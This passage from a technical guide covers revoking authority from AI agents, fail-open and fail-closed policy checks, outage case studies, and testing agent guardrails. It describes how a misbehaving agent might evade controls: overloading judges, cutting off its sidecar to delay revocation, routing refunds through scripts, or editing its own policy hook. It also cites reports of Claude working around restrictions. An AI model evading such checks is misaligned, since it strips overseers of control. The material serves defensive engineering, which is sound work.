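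Even that may leave work behind. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, list the things that can carry an agent's authority after the agent has stopped, including helper agents, queued messages, timers and reservations. For `support-17`, they might look like this:

| What remains | Why it can continue | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| A helper agent handling 30 complaints | It has its own token | Revoking every token that came from `support-17` |
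| 200 e-mails in the mail service's queue | The mail service accepted them before the revocation | A further check when each e-mail is due to go out |
| A job that retries failed refunds at midnight | The scheduler runs it under another account | Disabling the job and rejecting its refunds |
| A $300 refund marked as pending | The payment service has already approved it | A further check before the request goes to the card company |

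Cancelling the agent's task, ending its process and revoking its token could all succeed while every row in the table stayed active. Zhu and Wang therefore require a check at each service where an action takes effect. Their protocol gives every grant of permission a version number, and a revocation proceeds in four steps:

1. A central ledger retires the current version, say version 7. From then on, nobody can issue or delegate authority under it.
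2. The payment and mail services each install a *fence*, a rule that rejects any later action that relies on version 7.
3. Each service reports the actions it accepted before its fence was in place. The protocol also matches every message passed between services with a final outcome, so that work in transit doesn't disappear from the count.
4. A verifier combines the reports and returns one of three verdicts: finished, not finished, or impossible to tell.

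The last verdict matters for outside vendors. If a mail provider offers no way to list or block queued messages, a company can't show that the revocation is complete, no matter how long it waits.

Zhu and Wang tested whether the fence was necessary. A worker process scheduled an action, acknowledged a request to cancel, and then submitted the action anyway. With cancellation alone, the action went through in both runs. Retiring the version in the ledger without a fence didn't stop it either. With the version retired and the fence in place, the service rejected the action in both runs. It also rejected the action after a restart and when the request came from a process with an outdated copy of the ledger. The tests ran without any outside services, so they support the design's logic but don't show that real payment or mail providers can implement it.

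If one helper works for both `support-17` and `support-18`, shutting it down when `support-17` is revoked would interrupt legitimate work for `support-18`. VERA, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, lets a shared agent keep its access while at least one independent chain of permission remains. Zhu and Wang add that unfinished work for the revoked agent may continue only after a new authorization decision under the other permission. Otherwise, the helper could finish `support-17`'s fraudulent refunds under `support-18`'s authority.

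Some tokens make it hard even to find the helpers. With formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits, an agent can create a more restricted copy of its token and pass it to a helper without contacting the issuer, so the issuer has no list of copies. Parakhin quotes the OpenID Foundation's paper, which calls revocation across such delegation chains "largely unsolved". A company can avoid the problem by requiring helpers to get their tokens from the central service, which adds one request for each helper.

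### What revocation can't undo

Revoking access to data doesn't remove what the agent has already read. As Parakhin notes, an agent that has read 50 customer records still has them in its context, the text that the model works from. If `support-17` loses permission to read records but can still send e-mail, it can e-mail the records it has already read. The security team should block outgoing tools when it revokes access, end the session, and delete any summaries or stored results that came from the records. A new session that loads the old conversation would bring the data back.

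Revocation doesn't reverse refunds or e-mails that have already gone out. Zhu and Wang exclude such effects from their guarantee, even when their verifier reports that a revocation is finished.

To find the affected actions, the company needs to know when the security team withdrew the permission and when each gateway applied the change. If the team revoked `support-17` at 12:00:00 and a gateway stopped it at 12:00:40, someone should review every call the gateway allowed in those 40 seconds. They should also check the payment and mail services for later actions by the agent's helpers and scheduled jobs, which may not have passed through that gateway.

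## Deciding what happens when the policy service cannot be reached

The support company's design now relies heavily on one central decision service. The gateway uses it to check every e-mail and refund, and the sidecars use it about every 53 seconds to renew each agent's permission to read. If the service stops responding, the gateway immediately loses its check on e-mails and refunds, and within a minute no agent can look up an order.

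The company has to choose in advance what happens next. Suppose an agent requests a $40 refund at 12:05:

| Behaviour | What happens to the refund | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse (fail closed) | The gateway returns an error | Legitimate work stops |
| Allow (fail open) | The gateway passes it on unchecked | Anyone who can cause an outage can get past the policy |
| Continue on the last known policy, up to an age limit | The gateway decides with its own copy of the rules | Recent changes and revocations don't apply |
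| Ask a person | A supervisor decides | People are slow, and their approval tool may be down too |
| Permit only a small safe set of actions | The gateway refuses the refund but lets the agent hand the case to a colleague | Very little work gets done |

A gateway that only forwards questions can't continue on the last known policy unless it is given a policy engine and a recent copy of the policy beforehand. The copy doesn't help with refunds if the order database is also down.

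### How many calls an outage affects

Suppose the central service is available 99.9% of the time. Thirty days have 43,200 minutes, so the service is down for 43.2 of them. At 100 calls a second, the gateway and sidecars would have to refuse 259,200 calls or let them through unchecked:

| Kind of call | Calls in 43.2 minutes |
|---|---|
| Reads | 246,240 |
| E-mails | 12,701 |
| Refunds | 259 |

The policy would have allowed most of these calls anyway, so on an ordinary day failing open looks like the better choice.

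Failing open looks much worse if an agent misbehaves during the outage. Failing closed delays 259 refunds, worth about $10,400, whereas failing open lets a single agent pay out $24,000 a minute, or just over $1 million in 43.2 minutes, if it can find enough orders that the payment service will still refund.

With an age limit, the number of affected calls depends on how the downtime is divided:

$$N = v \times \max(0,\; D - (L - a))$$

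Here $v$ is the call rate, $D$ the length of the outage, $L$ the age limit and $a$ the age of the stored policy when the outage begins. If the stored policy is fresh at the start of each outage and the limit is ten minutes, ten outages of 4.32 minutes affect no calls. One outage of 43.2 minutes affects 199,200 calls, because its last 33.2 minutes are past the limit. Both cases count as 99.9% availability, so a reviewer should also ask how long the longest outages last.

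If the copy is two minutes old when the long outage starts, the outage affects 211,200 calls. Short outages can also affect calls if they come so close together that no update succeeds between them.

### The age limit is also the revocation latency

Suppose the security team revokes `support-17` at 12:01, a minute into the outage. The sidecars can't receive the news, so they keep applying the permissions they had at noon. With a ten-minute age limit, the agent can go on reading until 12:10. The age limit during an outage is therefore also the revocation latency during that outage, and any choice of limit trades one against the other:

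| Age limit | Calls refused in one 43.2-minute outage | Most calls by a revoked agent, at 10 a second |
|---|---|---|
| None (refuse at once) | 259,200 | about 1 |
| 1 minute | 253,200 | 600 |
| 10 minutes | 199,200 | 6,000 |
| 43.2 minutes | 0 | 25,920 |

The company can keep revocation fast on ordinary days by setting a short interval for renewing permissions and a longer limit on their age. If the sidecars try to renew permissions every minute and stop using them after ten, a revocation normally takes effect within about a minute. The ten-minute limit matters only when renewals fail. With a renewal interval $R$ and an age limit $L$, agents can keep working through any outage shorter than $L - R$, which is nine minutes here.

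The read permissions from the previous section don't yet work like this. They end after 50 reads or 60 seconds, and an agent may have only one read left when the outage begins. The sidecars could try to renew a permission at those points but keep allowing reads until it reaches 600 reads or ten minutes, whichever comes first. An average agent makes 570 reads in ten minutes, so the read limit would hardly affect it. A misbehaving agent making 10 reads a second would reach the limit after one minute, instead of making 6,000 reads in ten minutes.

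A second way to revoke permissions also helps. If the security team can block `support-17` directly at the payment service, a failure of the decision service doesn't delay the block. The block should use its own server and login, or the same outage may disable it.

### Browsers and certificates that nobody could check

Web browsers have a long public record of failing open. A website proves its identity with a certificate. If someone steals the site's private key, the organization that issued the certificate can revoke it before it expires. For years, browsers checked for revocation by asking the issuer through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP).

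Browsers often got no answer when they asked whether a certificate had been revoked. In ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, explained that they then accepted the certificate. They had good reasons for this "soft-fail". Hotel Wi-Fi, for example, often blocks every other site until the guest has logged in on a secure page, so the browser can't check whether that page's certificate has been revoked. Langley added in ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) that if browsers had refused to continue without an answer, an attacker could also have taken down many websites by overloading one OCSP service.

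But soft-fail gave almost no protection. To use a stolen certificate, an attacker has to intercept the traffic between the victim and the website. An attacker who can do that can normally also block the OCSP request, and the browser then accepts the revoked certificate. Langley compared the check to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. The check was also slow, taking a median of about 300 ms when it succeeded.

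He made an exception for signed software. An attacker who e-mails someone a malicious program usually can't block that person's OCSP requests, so even a check that fails open makes the attack harder. The value of such a check depends on whether the person who benefits from a failure can also cause it.

An agent may well be able to cause the outage itself. If the support company's gateway sends e-mails unchecked whenever the model judges time out, a misbehaving agent can overload the judges to get its own messages through. An agent that can change network settings on its machine might also cut its sidecar off from the central service to avoid a revocation. An age limit on the sidecar's policy data caps that delay at ten minutes.

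Chrome switched to sending browsers a list of important revocations in advance. An attacker can block these updates too, but has to keep blocking them from the moment of the revocation, instead of only during the attack. Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* points out that a list downloaded earlier on a trusted network still works when the attacker blocks everything else. A stored policy has the same advantage over a live query to the policy service. Chrome's list was incomplete, though, and couldn't handle large numbers of revocations.

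Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates, turned off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. At its peak that year, the service handled about 340 billion requests a month. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason, because each request revealed to the issuer which website a visitor at a particular IP address was opening. The service also took a lot of resources to run. Soft-fail wasn't a stated reason. Let's Encrypt now publishes revocations only as lists.

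Let's Encrypt also offers certificates that last 160 hours, a little under a week. Its *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* presents these partly as a way to depend less on unreliable revocation. Langley had suggested short lifetimes in 2014. A browser doesn't need to contact anyone to tell that a certificate has expired, so an attacker gains nothing by blocking its requests. If a website renews with three days left, the issuer can be down for two of them without affecting visitors.

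The same arrangement works for much shorter-lived agents. An agent making 10 calls a second could make 5.76 million in 160 hours.

### Two outages on the same day

On 12 June 2025, a faulty policy record took down much of Google Cloud. A component called Service Control checks each request to Google's programming interfaces for authorization, policy and quotas. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's status page, reproduces Google's full incident report:

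- On 29 May, Google released a new quota check with no code to handle missing values. The region-by-region rollout didn't reveal the mistake, because no policy used the new check yet.
- At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with blank fields reached every region within seconds. Service Control crashed, restarted and crashed again.
- Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. Within 40 minutes they had switched off the faulty check everywhere, and smaller regions began to recover.
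- One large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes, because the restarting copies of Service Control all read from the same database at once and overloaded it.

The policy service was unreachable here because its latest policy had crashed it. An age limit wouldn't have helped, since the policy was new. Service Control would probably have kept working if it had saved the previous version and gone back to it after the first crash.

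Google promised several changes, including distributing policy data more slowly and adding random delays between retries. It also promised to split Service Control into separate parts that fail open, so that a broken check would no longer stop requests. Engineers had recovered by bypassing the faulty quota check, as Google (2025) explained the next day, and failing open would make that bypass automatic.

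Failing open is reasonable for most quotas, because the provider loses little if a customer uses more than its share of a service for an hour. But Service Control also authorizes requests, and Google's promise doesn't distinguish authorization checks from quota checks. Failing open on authorization could let callers reach data they have no right to.

Some quotas are also safety controls. The support company's limit of ten refunds an hour, for example, caps a misbehaving agent's losses at $400 an hour. If the database behind the gateway's shared counter goes down, the gateway should stop issuing refunds.

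Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for other companies, had an outage that began three minutes after Google's. One of its products, Access, controls who can log in to a company's internal applications. Access kept its policies and user identities in a storage service called Workers KV, which depended on an outside cloud provider that had failed. (Cloudflare didn't name the provider in its report.)

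Hartman and Desai (2025) explain in *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* that Access fails closed by design when it can't fetch a policy or an identity. For 2 hours and 28 minutes, every login that depended on a person's identity failed. Logins by software with service tokens kept working, as did rules based on network addresses, because neither needed the missing data.

This was the safe failure for a login system, but some of the details are worrying:

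- **The emergency override failed too.** Cloudflare's WARP program connects employees' devices to the company network, and administrators have an override to disconnect it in an emergency. The override also depended on Workers KV.
- **A partial bypass weakened another check.** Turnstile, which distinguishes people from bots, gives visitors a token to prove they have passed. Engineers used a prepared switch to keep it from blocking people, but while the switch was on, someone could use a valid token more than once.
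- **Engineers had to improvise.** More than an hour into the outage, one team began changing its product so that it could work without the rules about identity and devices.

Cloudflare's planned fixes focus on redundancy, so that losing one storage provider no longer stops Access. The company had known about the risk. According to Cloudflare's *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* (2025), it had moved to a single provider earlier that year as a temporary simplification.

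Dependencies like these reduce availability even when each one is reliable. Suppose a decision service, its database and its login system each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently. All three work at once only 99.7% of the time, so the expected downtime over 30 days is about 130 minutes, compared with 43 minutes for any one of them alone.

An age limit also does little in outages as long as these, since a ten-minute limit would have covered only a small part of either one. To work through all of Cloudflare's outage, the support company's sidecars would have had to trust old permissions for about two and a half hours. In that time, a revoked agent making 10 calls a second could have made nearly 89,000 calls. An age limit is useful for short interruptions, but the company needs another plan for long ones.

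### Failure settings in Envoy and Kubernetes

Many gateways use Envoy, a proxy that can ask an external service to authorize each request. Kubernetes can ask a webhook about changes to a cluster, which is a group of machines that it manages together. Both have a setting for what happens if no answer comes:

| | Envoy external authorization | Kubernetes admission webhook |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | `failure_mode_allow` | `failurePolicy` |
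| Default | `false` (refuse) | `Fail` (refuse) |
| Alternative | `true` (allow) | `Ignore` (allow) |
| Timeout in an example configuration | 0.25 seconds | 3 seconds |

The reference on pkg.go.dev gives the Envoy default, and Envoy's *External Authorization* gives its timeout. Notist's *The Wonders and Woes of Webhooks* gives the Kubernetes default. The three-second timeout is from Open Policy Agent's *Failing Closed*, which covers Gatekeeper, a webhook that applies OPA policies to Kubernetes.

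Neither setting provides an age limit, human approval or a safe set of actions. A company that wants any of these has to build it into the decision point or the gateway.

The timeout matters as much as the choice to fail open or closed. Son's model judge takes 358 ms, so a gateway that copied the 250 ms timeout in Envoy's example would stop waiting on every e-mail before the judge finished. If the gateway also failed open, the judge's decisions would never affect an e-mail, even with every service running normally. An operator could notice this from the Envoy counter for requests allowed through because of an error.

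Higress, another gateway with the same setting, can also add a header to each of these requests showing that the authorization service had failed, according to Higress' *External Authentication*. The payment service could refuse any refund request with that header, so reads could fail open at the gateway while refunds were still blocked.

When Higress is set to refuse requests if it can't reach the authorization service, it returns status 403 by default. Envoy uses the same code for an ordinary denial. An agent that receives a 403 can't tell whether the policy forbids the refund or the service is briefly down, and it might wrongly tell the customer that the company has rejected the claim. Higress lets operators change the code, and 503, which means "temporarily unavailable", would be clearer.

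Failing closed can also prevent a failed policy service from restarting. Kubernetes' *Add more suggestions for avoiding deadlocks to webhook docs* (2025) warns about this risk for webhooks that run inside the cluster they protect. Suppose a webhook must approve every new program that starts in the cluster, and the machine running the webhook fails. Kubernetes can't start a replacement, because the replacement also needs the webhook's approval.

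iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings* traces outages of this kind to a combination of reasonable choices, such as failing closed and applying the webhook to every resource. Its suggested emergency repair is to switch the webhook to `Ignore` or delete its configuration. It is safer to prevent the problem by excluding the parts of the cluster that recovery depends on. The example in Notist's slides does this for `kube-system`, where Kubernetes runs its own components.

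A company that uses agents for maintenance can create the same deadlock. Suppose an operations agent restarts crashed programs with a `restart_service` tool, and every call to that tool needs approval from the decision service. If the decision service crashes, the gateway refuses the call that would restart it. The company could permit that one restart in advance, or give engineers a way to restart the service without going through the gateway.

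### Calls that a check cannot judge, and actions to permit in advance

A check can also lack an answer when nothing is down. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a guardrail that compares each tool call with a formally verified policy. It refuses any call whose effect it can't determine. In tests on DTap, a benchmark that mixes ordinary tasks with attacks, it refused 5,792 calls for this reason, including:

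- 2,728 general shell commands;
- 1,143 financial trades;
- 1,082 changes to telecom records.

About 40% of the 5,792 calls came from harmless tasks, but this kind of refusal caused few of the failures on those tasks. Agents failed 1,918 harmless tasks with LeanGuard that they completed without it, and only 103 of these failures started with a check that failed closed. Most of the other tasks needed data changes that the test policy never permitted. The tests used five fairly small models, and the counts depend on which tools the researchers had described to LeanGuard. Still, the results suggest that a company can often reduce the disruption from failing closed by describing its common tools properly. It can't do this for a general shell, since nobody can list in advance everything a shell command might do.

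A few actions should remain available even when everything else stops. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes this for robots controlled by a language model. Ordinary actions fail closed, but a separate policy permits a small set of emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position or asking a person for help. Refusing every action could itself be dangerous, for example if the robot is gripping someone's arm.

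Even safe actions need conditions. In an early run, the researchers meant to let a robot return to base only when its battery was low, but they left that condition out of the policy, so the system accepted a return it should have refused. When they added the condition and replayed the action, the system rejected it.

For a support agent, the emergency actions could be to hand the case to a person, send a fixed message saying that a reply will take longer than usual, and end the task. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the message or choose the address. Otherwise, an attacker could use the agent to send arbitrary e-mails during an outage.

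### A behaviour for each kind of tool

Two questions settle most cases: whether the company can undo a wrong call, and what it costs to wait. For the support company:

| Tool | Can the company undo a wrong call? | Cost of waiting an hour | During an outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | No, the agent has already received the data | High, because nearly every task needs them | Last known policy for up to 600 reads or ten minutes, then refuse |
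| E-mails | No | Usually low | Hold, then check again before sending |
| Refunds | Only by recovering the money | Low | Hold, then check again before paying |
| `run_script` | Often impossible to tell | Low | Refuse |
| Handing a case to a person | Yes | High | Always permit |

The company accepts old permissions only for reads. A read can't be undone either, but holding the e-mails makes it less dangerous, because an agent that reads too much has fewer ways to send the data anywhere. Allowing reads also lets agents keep preparing replies during a short outage. For more sensitive records, such as medical ones, the company should refuse reads at once.

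Holding a refund for 43 minutes rarely does much harm, since card refunds usually take days to reach the customer. It makes sense for supervisors to handle only the few urgent cases, on a screen that doesn't depend on the decision service or its login system. The agents request six refunds a minute, so if each review takes two minutes, reviewing every refund would occupy 12 supervisors full time.

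If the server that supplies policies goes down, the decision service can keep running but will answer from an old policy. For refunds, the company can treat a policy more than ten minutes old as an outage, because delaying a refund does little harm. For reads, an alarm is enough unless the security team has an urgent change to publish.

The gateway should check held calls again when the policy service returns. If the security team revoked `support-17` during the outage, this check stops the agent's waiting e-mails and refunds. Each held e-mail should also have an expiry time, because a message that promises a delivery "this afternoon" shouldn't go out in the evening. The gateway should pass expired messages to a person.

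The backlog can take much longer to clear than the outage lasted. After a 43.2-minute outage, 12,701 e-mails are waiting. New ones arrive at 4.9 a second, and the two model judges can handle about 5.6, which leaves 0.7 a second for the backlog. Clearing it would take about five hours. With four judges, it would take about 34 minutes.

Agents can make the recovery harder by repeating refused calls. In a separate set of LeanGuard tests, agents that received only a refusal made 983 blocked calls for 620 different actions, or about 1.6 attempts each. When LeanGuard also gave a reason and a hint, they made 719 blocked calls for 526 actions, or about 1.4 each. The gateway should therefore tell the agent that the refund is on hold and that it need not repeat the call. The gateway and sidecars should also wait a random time before reconnecting, to avoid the kind of overload that slowed Google's recovery.

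When a connection breaks, some refunds will already be on their way to the payment service, and the gateway won't have confirmation that they went through. LeanGuard, by Sankar and colleagues, records each action before it starts. If the outcome is unknown, it keeps the record and doesn't retry automatically. The support company can do the same and look up each uncertain refund in the payment service's records before trying again.

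## Testing what agent software does when its check breaks

A written plan for outages doesn't guarantee that the software follows it. Suppose the support company has decided to hold every refund when the decision service can't answer, and a developer writes this for the gateway:

```python
try:
    reply = ask_decision_service(call, timeout=1.0)
    allowed = reply["decision"]
except Exception:
    allowed = True   # don't stop agents for a network glitch
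```

If the service denies a refund, `allowed` is false and the gateway stops the call. If the service is down, takes two seconds to answer, or leaves out `decision`, the last line runs and the refund goes through. A test that only tries a forbidden refund never reaches that line.

An unreadable answer can also get past the error handler. If the service returns the text "false" instead of the value `false`, no exception occurs. A later `if allowed:` then lets the refund through, because Python treats any non-empty text as true.

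### How common this is in agent software

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 popular open-source agents, including coding agents, browser agents and personal assistants. It found 496 call sites, places where the program calls a language model and acts on the reply. For example, the model might choose the next tool or judge whether an action is allowed.

A missing check leaves no trace in the code, so the researchers needed a separate standard to compare the code with. They used four AI agents for this:

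1. One agent read the code and described what each model call has to achieve, without describing how the code does it.
2. Another agent, which had no access to the code, used that description to list the conditions the program should enforce.
3. A third agent read the code and listed the conditions the program really enforces.
4. The last agent compared the two lists.

Human reviewers checked every step, either in full or on a sample.

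The programs failed to fully enforce 63% of the 2,699 expected conditions, even though 82% of call sites had checks in code both before and after the model call. Only 26 of the 492 call sites with a verdict (5.3%) met all their expected conditions.

The 5.3% figure is strict because it counts only call sites that met every condition. A call site with four conditions and an independent 37% chance of meeting each would meet all four only about 2% of the time. The median call site met a third of its conditions, which better reflects the typical state of the code. Other analysts might also have listed somewhat different conditions.

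In 146 cases, spread over 30 of the 40 systems, the program failed open by using a default value or passing the failure on as a normal result when it should have rejected an invalid reply. Most of these cases are probably not broken policy checks, because only 50 of the 496 call sites use a model's verdict or score to decide what runs next. At the other sites, a bad default may just make the agent less useful.

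### A policy enforcer with five ways to say yes

One of the clearest cases is in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. It has an optional policy enforcer that uses a model to check whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. The model can output "allow", "deny" or "ask the user". But the surrounding function returns "allow" if the reply is empty or can't be parsed, or if the request to the model fails. Five of the function's six return paths allow the call.

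The enforcer turns every error into an ordinary "allow", so the two guards later in the program, which fail closed when a checker reports an error, never receive one. A separate result for failed evaluations, like Indeterminate in the OASIS draft, would let those guards refuse the call.

The finding applies to only some of Gemini CLI's permissions. Google's *Policy engine* describes a separate system of fixed rules, in which an administrator's rules override a user's.

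Weng and colleagues also describe a check that approves after some failures and rejects after others. STORM, a program that researches and writes articles, asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate. The code rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so it treats a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer as approval. But if the code raises an exception, it rejects the topic.

In Skyvern, an agent that operates a web browser, the policy engine denied a click in every test run, but the code that carries out clicks never read the decision. Anyone who looked only at the policy engine's decisions would have concluded that the check worked.

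### How many of the gaps were dangerous

Most of the gaps had no security consequences. Many had no effect on what the program did with the model's reply, and in other cases a later check stopped the bad value. The researchers narrowed them down as follows:

| | All gaps | Fail-open handling |
|---|---|---|
| Expected conditions that the code didn't fully enforce | 1,697 | 146 |
| Gaps on a workable route from a bad reply to harm | 290 | 23 |
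| Gaps where enforcing the condition would close or narrow that route | 114 | 1 |

The 114 gaps came from 60 separate weaknesses, and the researchers triggered 38 of these weaknesses. They wrote a fix of 1 to 366 lines of code for each, and every fix stopped the original attack. In 23 cases, no variant of the attack worked either. Some of the other 15 would need a judgement about meaning that a fixed pattern can't make.

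Only one of the 114 gaps involved fail-open handling, so the successful fixes are mostly evidence about other problems, such as programs that run a tool they never offered to the model. The low number doesn't mean that failing open is safe, because the study looked for harm from replies that an attacker had influenced or that the model had got wrong. It didn't test outages of the model service, which is when failing open matters most. It also excluded gaps that need a non-default setting, and Gemini CLI's enforcer is optional.

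### Hooks in Claude Code and Cursor

Claude Code and Cursor, an AI code editor, both support hooks. Many of these are small scripts, and a script's *exit code* (the number a program returns when it finishes) tells the agent's software what to do. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* and Cursor's *Hooks* document what happens when a hook fails:

| What the hook does | Claude Code, default | Claude Code, `onFailure: "block"` | Cursor, default | Cursor, `failClosed: true` |
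|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exits with code 2 | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Crashes with code 1 and no output | Continues | Blocks | Continues | Blocks |
| Exceeds its timeout | Continues | Blocks | Continues | Blocks |
| Returns invalid JSON with code 0 | Continues | Blocks | Continues | Blocks |
| Gets an HTTP error from a policy server | Continues | Blocks | No HTTP hooks | No HTTP hooks |

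In Claude Code, "continues" means the call goes on to the ordinary permission rules, which may still deny it or ask a person. If those rules allow the tool, nothing else stops the call.

These defaults can surprise people who write policy hooks. Programs conventionally exit with code 1 on failure, but in both products only exit code 2 reliably blocks the call. A web developer might make a policy server return status 403 ("forbidden") to deny a call, but Claude Code would treat that as a failed hook and continue. To deny the call, the server has to return a success status with the denial in a JSON body.

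Claude Code normally waits up to ten minutes for a script or HTTP hook, so if a policy server stalls, a tool call could be delayed that long and then proceed anyway.

The `onFailure` setting requires Claude Code version 2.1.295 or later, so a company that relies on it should check the version on every machine. It works for hooks that run a command or send an HTTP request, but not for commands that run in the background.

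Even with this setting, Claude Code doesn't treat some broken answers as failures. It treats a script's output as plain text if the output begins with an opening brace but doesn't end with a closing one. Under Anthropic's rules, a script that exits with code 0 after its JSON denial is cut off therefore counts as a success with no decision. An HTTP reply with a success status and an empty body has the same effect. Scripts can avoid the first problem by denying calls with exit code 2, which blocks the call regardless of the output.

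The default can also depend on what other software is installed. On Windows without Git Bash, which provides a Unix-style shell, a failed script hook can block the call. Once someone installs Git Bash, the same hook may let calls continue when it fails. Hooks that developers write as functions in Anthropic's Agent SDK behave differently and block the call if they time out.

Cursor's general hook for all tools accepts the answer "ask" but doesn't enforce it, so a team can't rely on that hook to get a person's approval. Cursor's cloud agents sometimes begin in a read-only environment, where hooks don't run. The hook for MCP tools isn't available to cloud agents in any environment. Setting `failClosed` doesn't help in either cloud case, because it only applies when a hook fails, and these hooks never start.

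### Two failures that Cursor users reported

A user's report on Cursor's forum, *beforeShellExecution hook*, describes a hook that should have blocked `git push`, which uploads code. The hook copied the forbidden command into its explanation. When the command contained quotation marks or line breaks, the explanation was no longer valid JSON, and Cursor ran the command. Cursor agreed in its reply that failing open was the wrong default for security hooks.

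The agent writes the commands that such a hook checks, so the agent's text can break the check. A hook should build its reply with a JSON library, which handles special characters correctly, or leave the agent's text out of it.

Another user had the opposite problem in July 2026, after setting a hook to fail closed. According to *Agent Shell hard-locks*, an internal fault in Cursor stopped the hook from starting, so Cursor refused the agent's shell commands. Reloading the window fixed the problem, which sometimes went away by itself within minutes. One log contained 163 of these errors. Cursor has since fixed the cause, but it still treats a hook that can't start as a denial.

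The user argued that an internal fault should be recoverable instead of blocking the shell for the whole session, and Cursor agreed. Both still recommended keeping the fail-closed setting. The software could recover without running the command unchecked. It could refuse the command, try to restart the hook, and tell the user that the check had failed. Two forum reports can't show how often such failures happen, but they show why a test should look for both commands that run unchecked and a shell that stays blocked.

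### A test procedure

The support company can test its design on a copy of the gateway and sidecars, connected to a fake payment service that records every request. A script should send the calls, because a live agent might not make the call the test needs. Weng and colleagues studied 60 weaknesses, and 22 never triggered. In 15 of those 22, the model or a filter around it prevented the harmful reply. A test with that model would have passed even though the program lacked a check, and the result could change if someone switched models.

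The engineer should first request a valid $40 refund with everything working. Exactly one refund should reach the fake payment service. Without this control, a broken test script that sends nothing would appear to pass every test for blocked refunds.

The next step is to cause each failure in turn. The expected results follow from the behaviour that the company chose for outages:

| Test | Expected result for a refund | Expected result for a read |
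|---|---|---|
| Stop the decision service for 11 minutes | The gateway holds the call, checks it again after the restart, and sends it once if the policy still allows it | The sidecar uses its last permission for up to 600 reads or ten minutes, then refuses |
| Make the service answer "allow" one second after the timeout | The gateway holds the call and ignores the late answer | The sidecar keeps using its last permission, within the same limits |
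| Return garbage | The gateway holds the call | The sidecar keeps using its last permission, within the same limits |
| Load a policy that is 11 minutes old | The gateway holds the call | The sidecar allows the read, and an alarm goes off |
| Crash the gateway or sidecar before it decides | No request reaches the payment service | The read fails, with no other route to the data |
| Deny the call | No refund or confirmation e-mail goes out | No customer data reaches the agent |

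"Garbage" should include several different replies, since each may take a different path through the code:

- an empty reply with a success status;
- a JSON reply that stops halfway;
- a web page with an error message and status 200;
- valid JSON without a `decision` field;
- the text "false" in place of the value.

For the denial test, the engineer can request a $60 refund on an order that cost $40, then check the fake payment service to see whether the refund went through. A "deny" in the gateway's log isn't enough, because the decision may go unread, as it did in Skyvern.

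The same tests should cover e-mails, which the gateway should hold as it does refunds, and `run_script`, which it should refuse. The agent should be able to hand a case to a person in every test, including when the gateway is down. If it can't, the company has the same kind of problem as the Cursor user who couldn't run commands. Approval pauses need a separate test, because another action may run while a person is deciding.

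A delay just under the timeout is also worth testing. The refund should succeed, which confirms that the timeout is long enough for a healthy but slow service.

One run of each test can easily miss an intermittent fault. In the Cursor case, hooks succeeded and failed within the same session. Suppose a fault lets through one call in 100, independently each time. The chance of missing it in $n$ attempts is

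$$P(\text{miss}) = 0.99^n.$$

If a fault in the gateway appears in about one attempt in a hundred, ten attempts would miss it about 90% of the time, while 300 would miss it about 5% of the time. At ten calls a second, 300 attempts take half a minute. Each attempt should refund a different order, so that the payment service's own rule against repeated refunds doesn't hide the fault.

If several checks protect the same tool, the engineer should also test each one with the others switched off. For example, the engineer can test a guard that comes after a policy enforcer by sending an error straight to the guard. A second test should make the enforcer fail and confirm that the error reaches the guard. Gemini CLI would pass the first test and fail the second.

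Anthropic suggests testing Claude Code by configuring a hook whose script doesn't exist, setting `onFailure` to "block", and asking Claude to run a harmless command such as `ls`. Claude Code should refuse, with an error that includes `failed; blocking because onFailure is "block"`. Without the setting, `ls` runs. A company should repeat this test on each operating system it uses and after each update, since the failure behaviour depends on both.

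### What the agent does after a refusal

Scripted calls can't show how an agent will react when the gateway refuses a call, so this part of the test needs a live model. An agent that can't issue a $150 refund might hand the case to a person. It might instead repeat the call, split it into smaller refunds, give the customer store credit, or promise the money by e-mail anyway.

A blocked agent could realistically try another route. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions to reach data or web pages, though with minimal real-world impact.

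After refusing the refund, the engineer should let the agent finish its task and then check every service the agent could have used. The test passes if the agent hasn't issued a substitute refund or store credit, or sent an e-mail promising either. The test is worth repeating with each new model, because another model may react differently to the same refusal.

The text of the refusal can also affect what the agent tries next. When a Claude Code hook blocks a call, the model receives the hook's error message. If the hook fails because its script is missing, that message can include the script's location. A coding agent might then try to help by replacing the script, and so write its own policy check. The hook's files should therefore be kept where the agent can't edit them.

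The system also needs a limit on how many times it can refuse an agent before it responds in another way. Anthropic uses a strict version of this for models that try to escape a testing environment. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that a classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

That would be excessive for a support agent that requests $60 on a $40 order, which may just be a mistake. The company could give the agent one chance to correct the amount, then hand the case to a person after a second refusal on the same order. But if the agent tries to reach the payment service through `run_script`, the gateway should end the task immediately and alert the security team.

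## Keeping a complete record of decisions and actions

If an alert shows that `support-17` tried to reach the payment service through `run_script`, the security team will want to know what else the agent did that day. It has to rely on *decision records*, log entries that record each call the gateway judged, the policy version it applied, and its decision. The log has *integrity* if no one has altered its entries, and *completeness* if every action has an entry.

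Hash chains and digital signatures can show that someone changed a log, but not that an action was never logged. In a hash chain, each entry includes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the previous one, so if someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. A digital signature shows which key signed the entries and whether they have changed since.

### Why a signature can't reveal a missing entry

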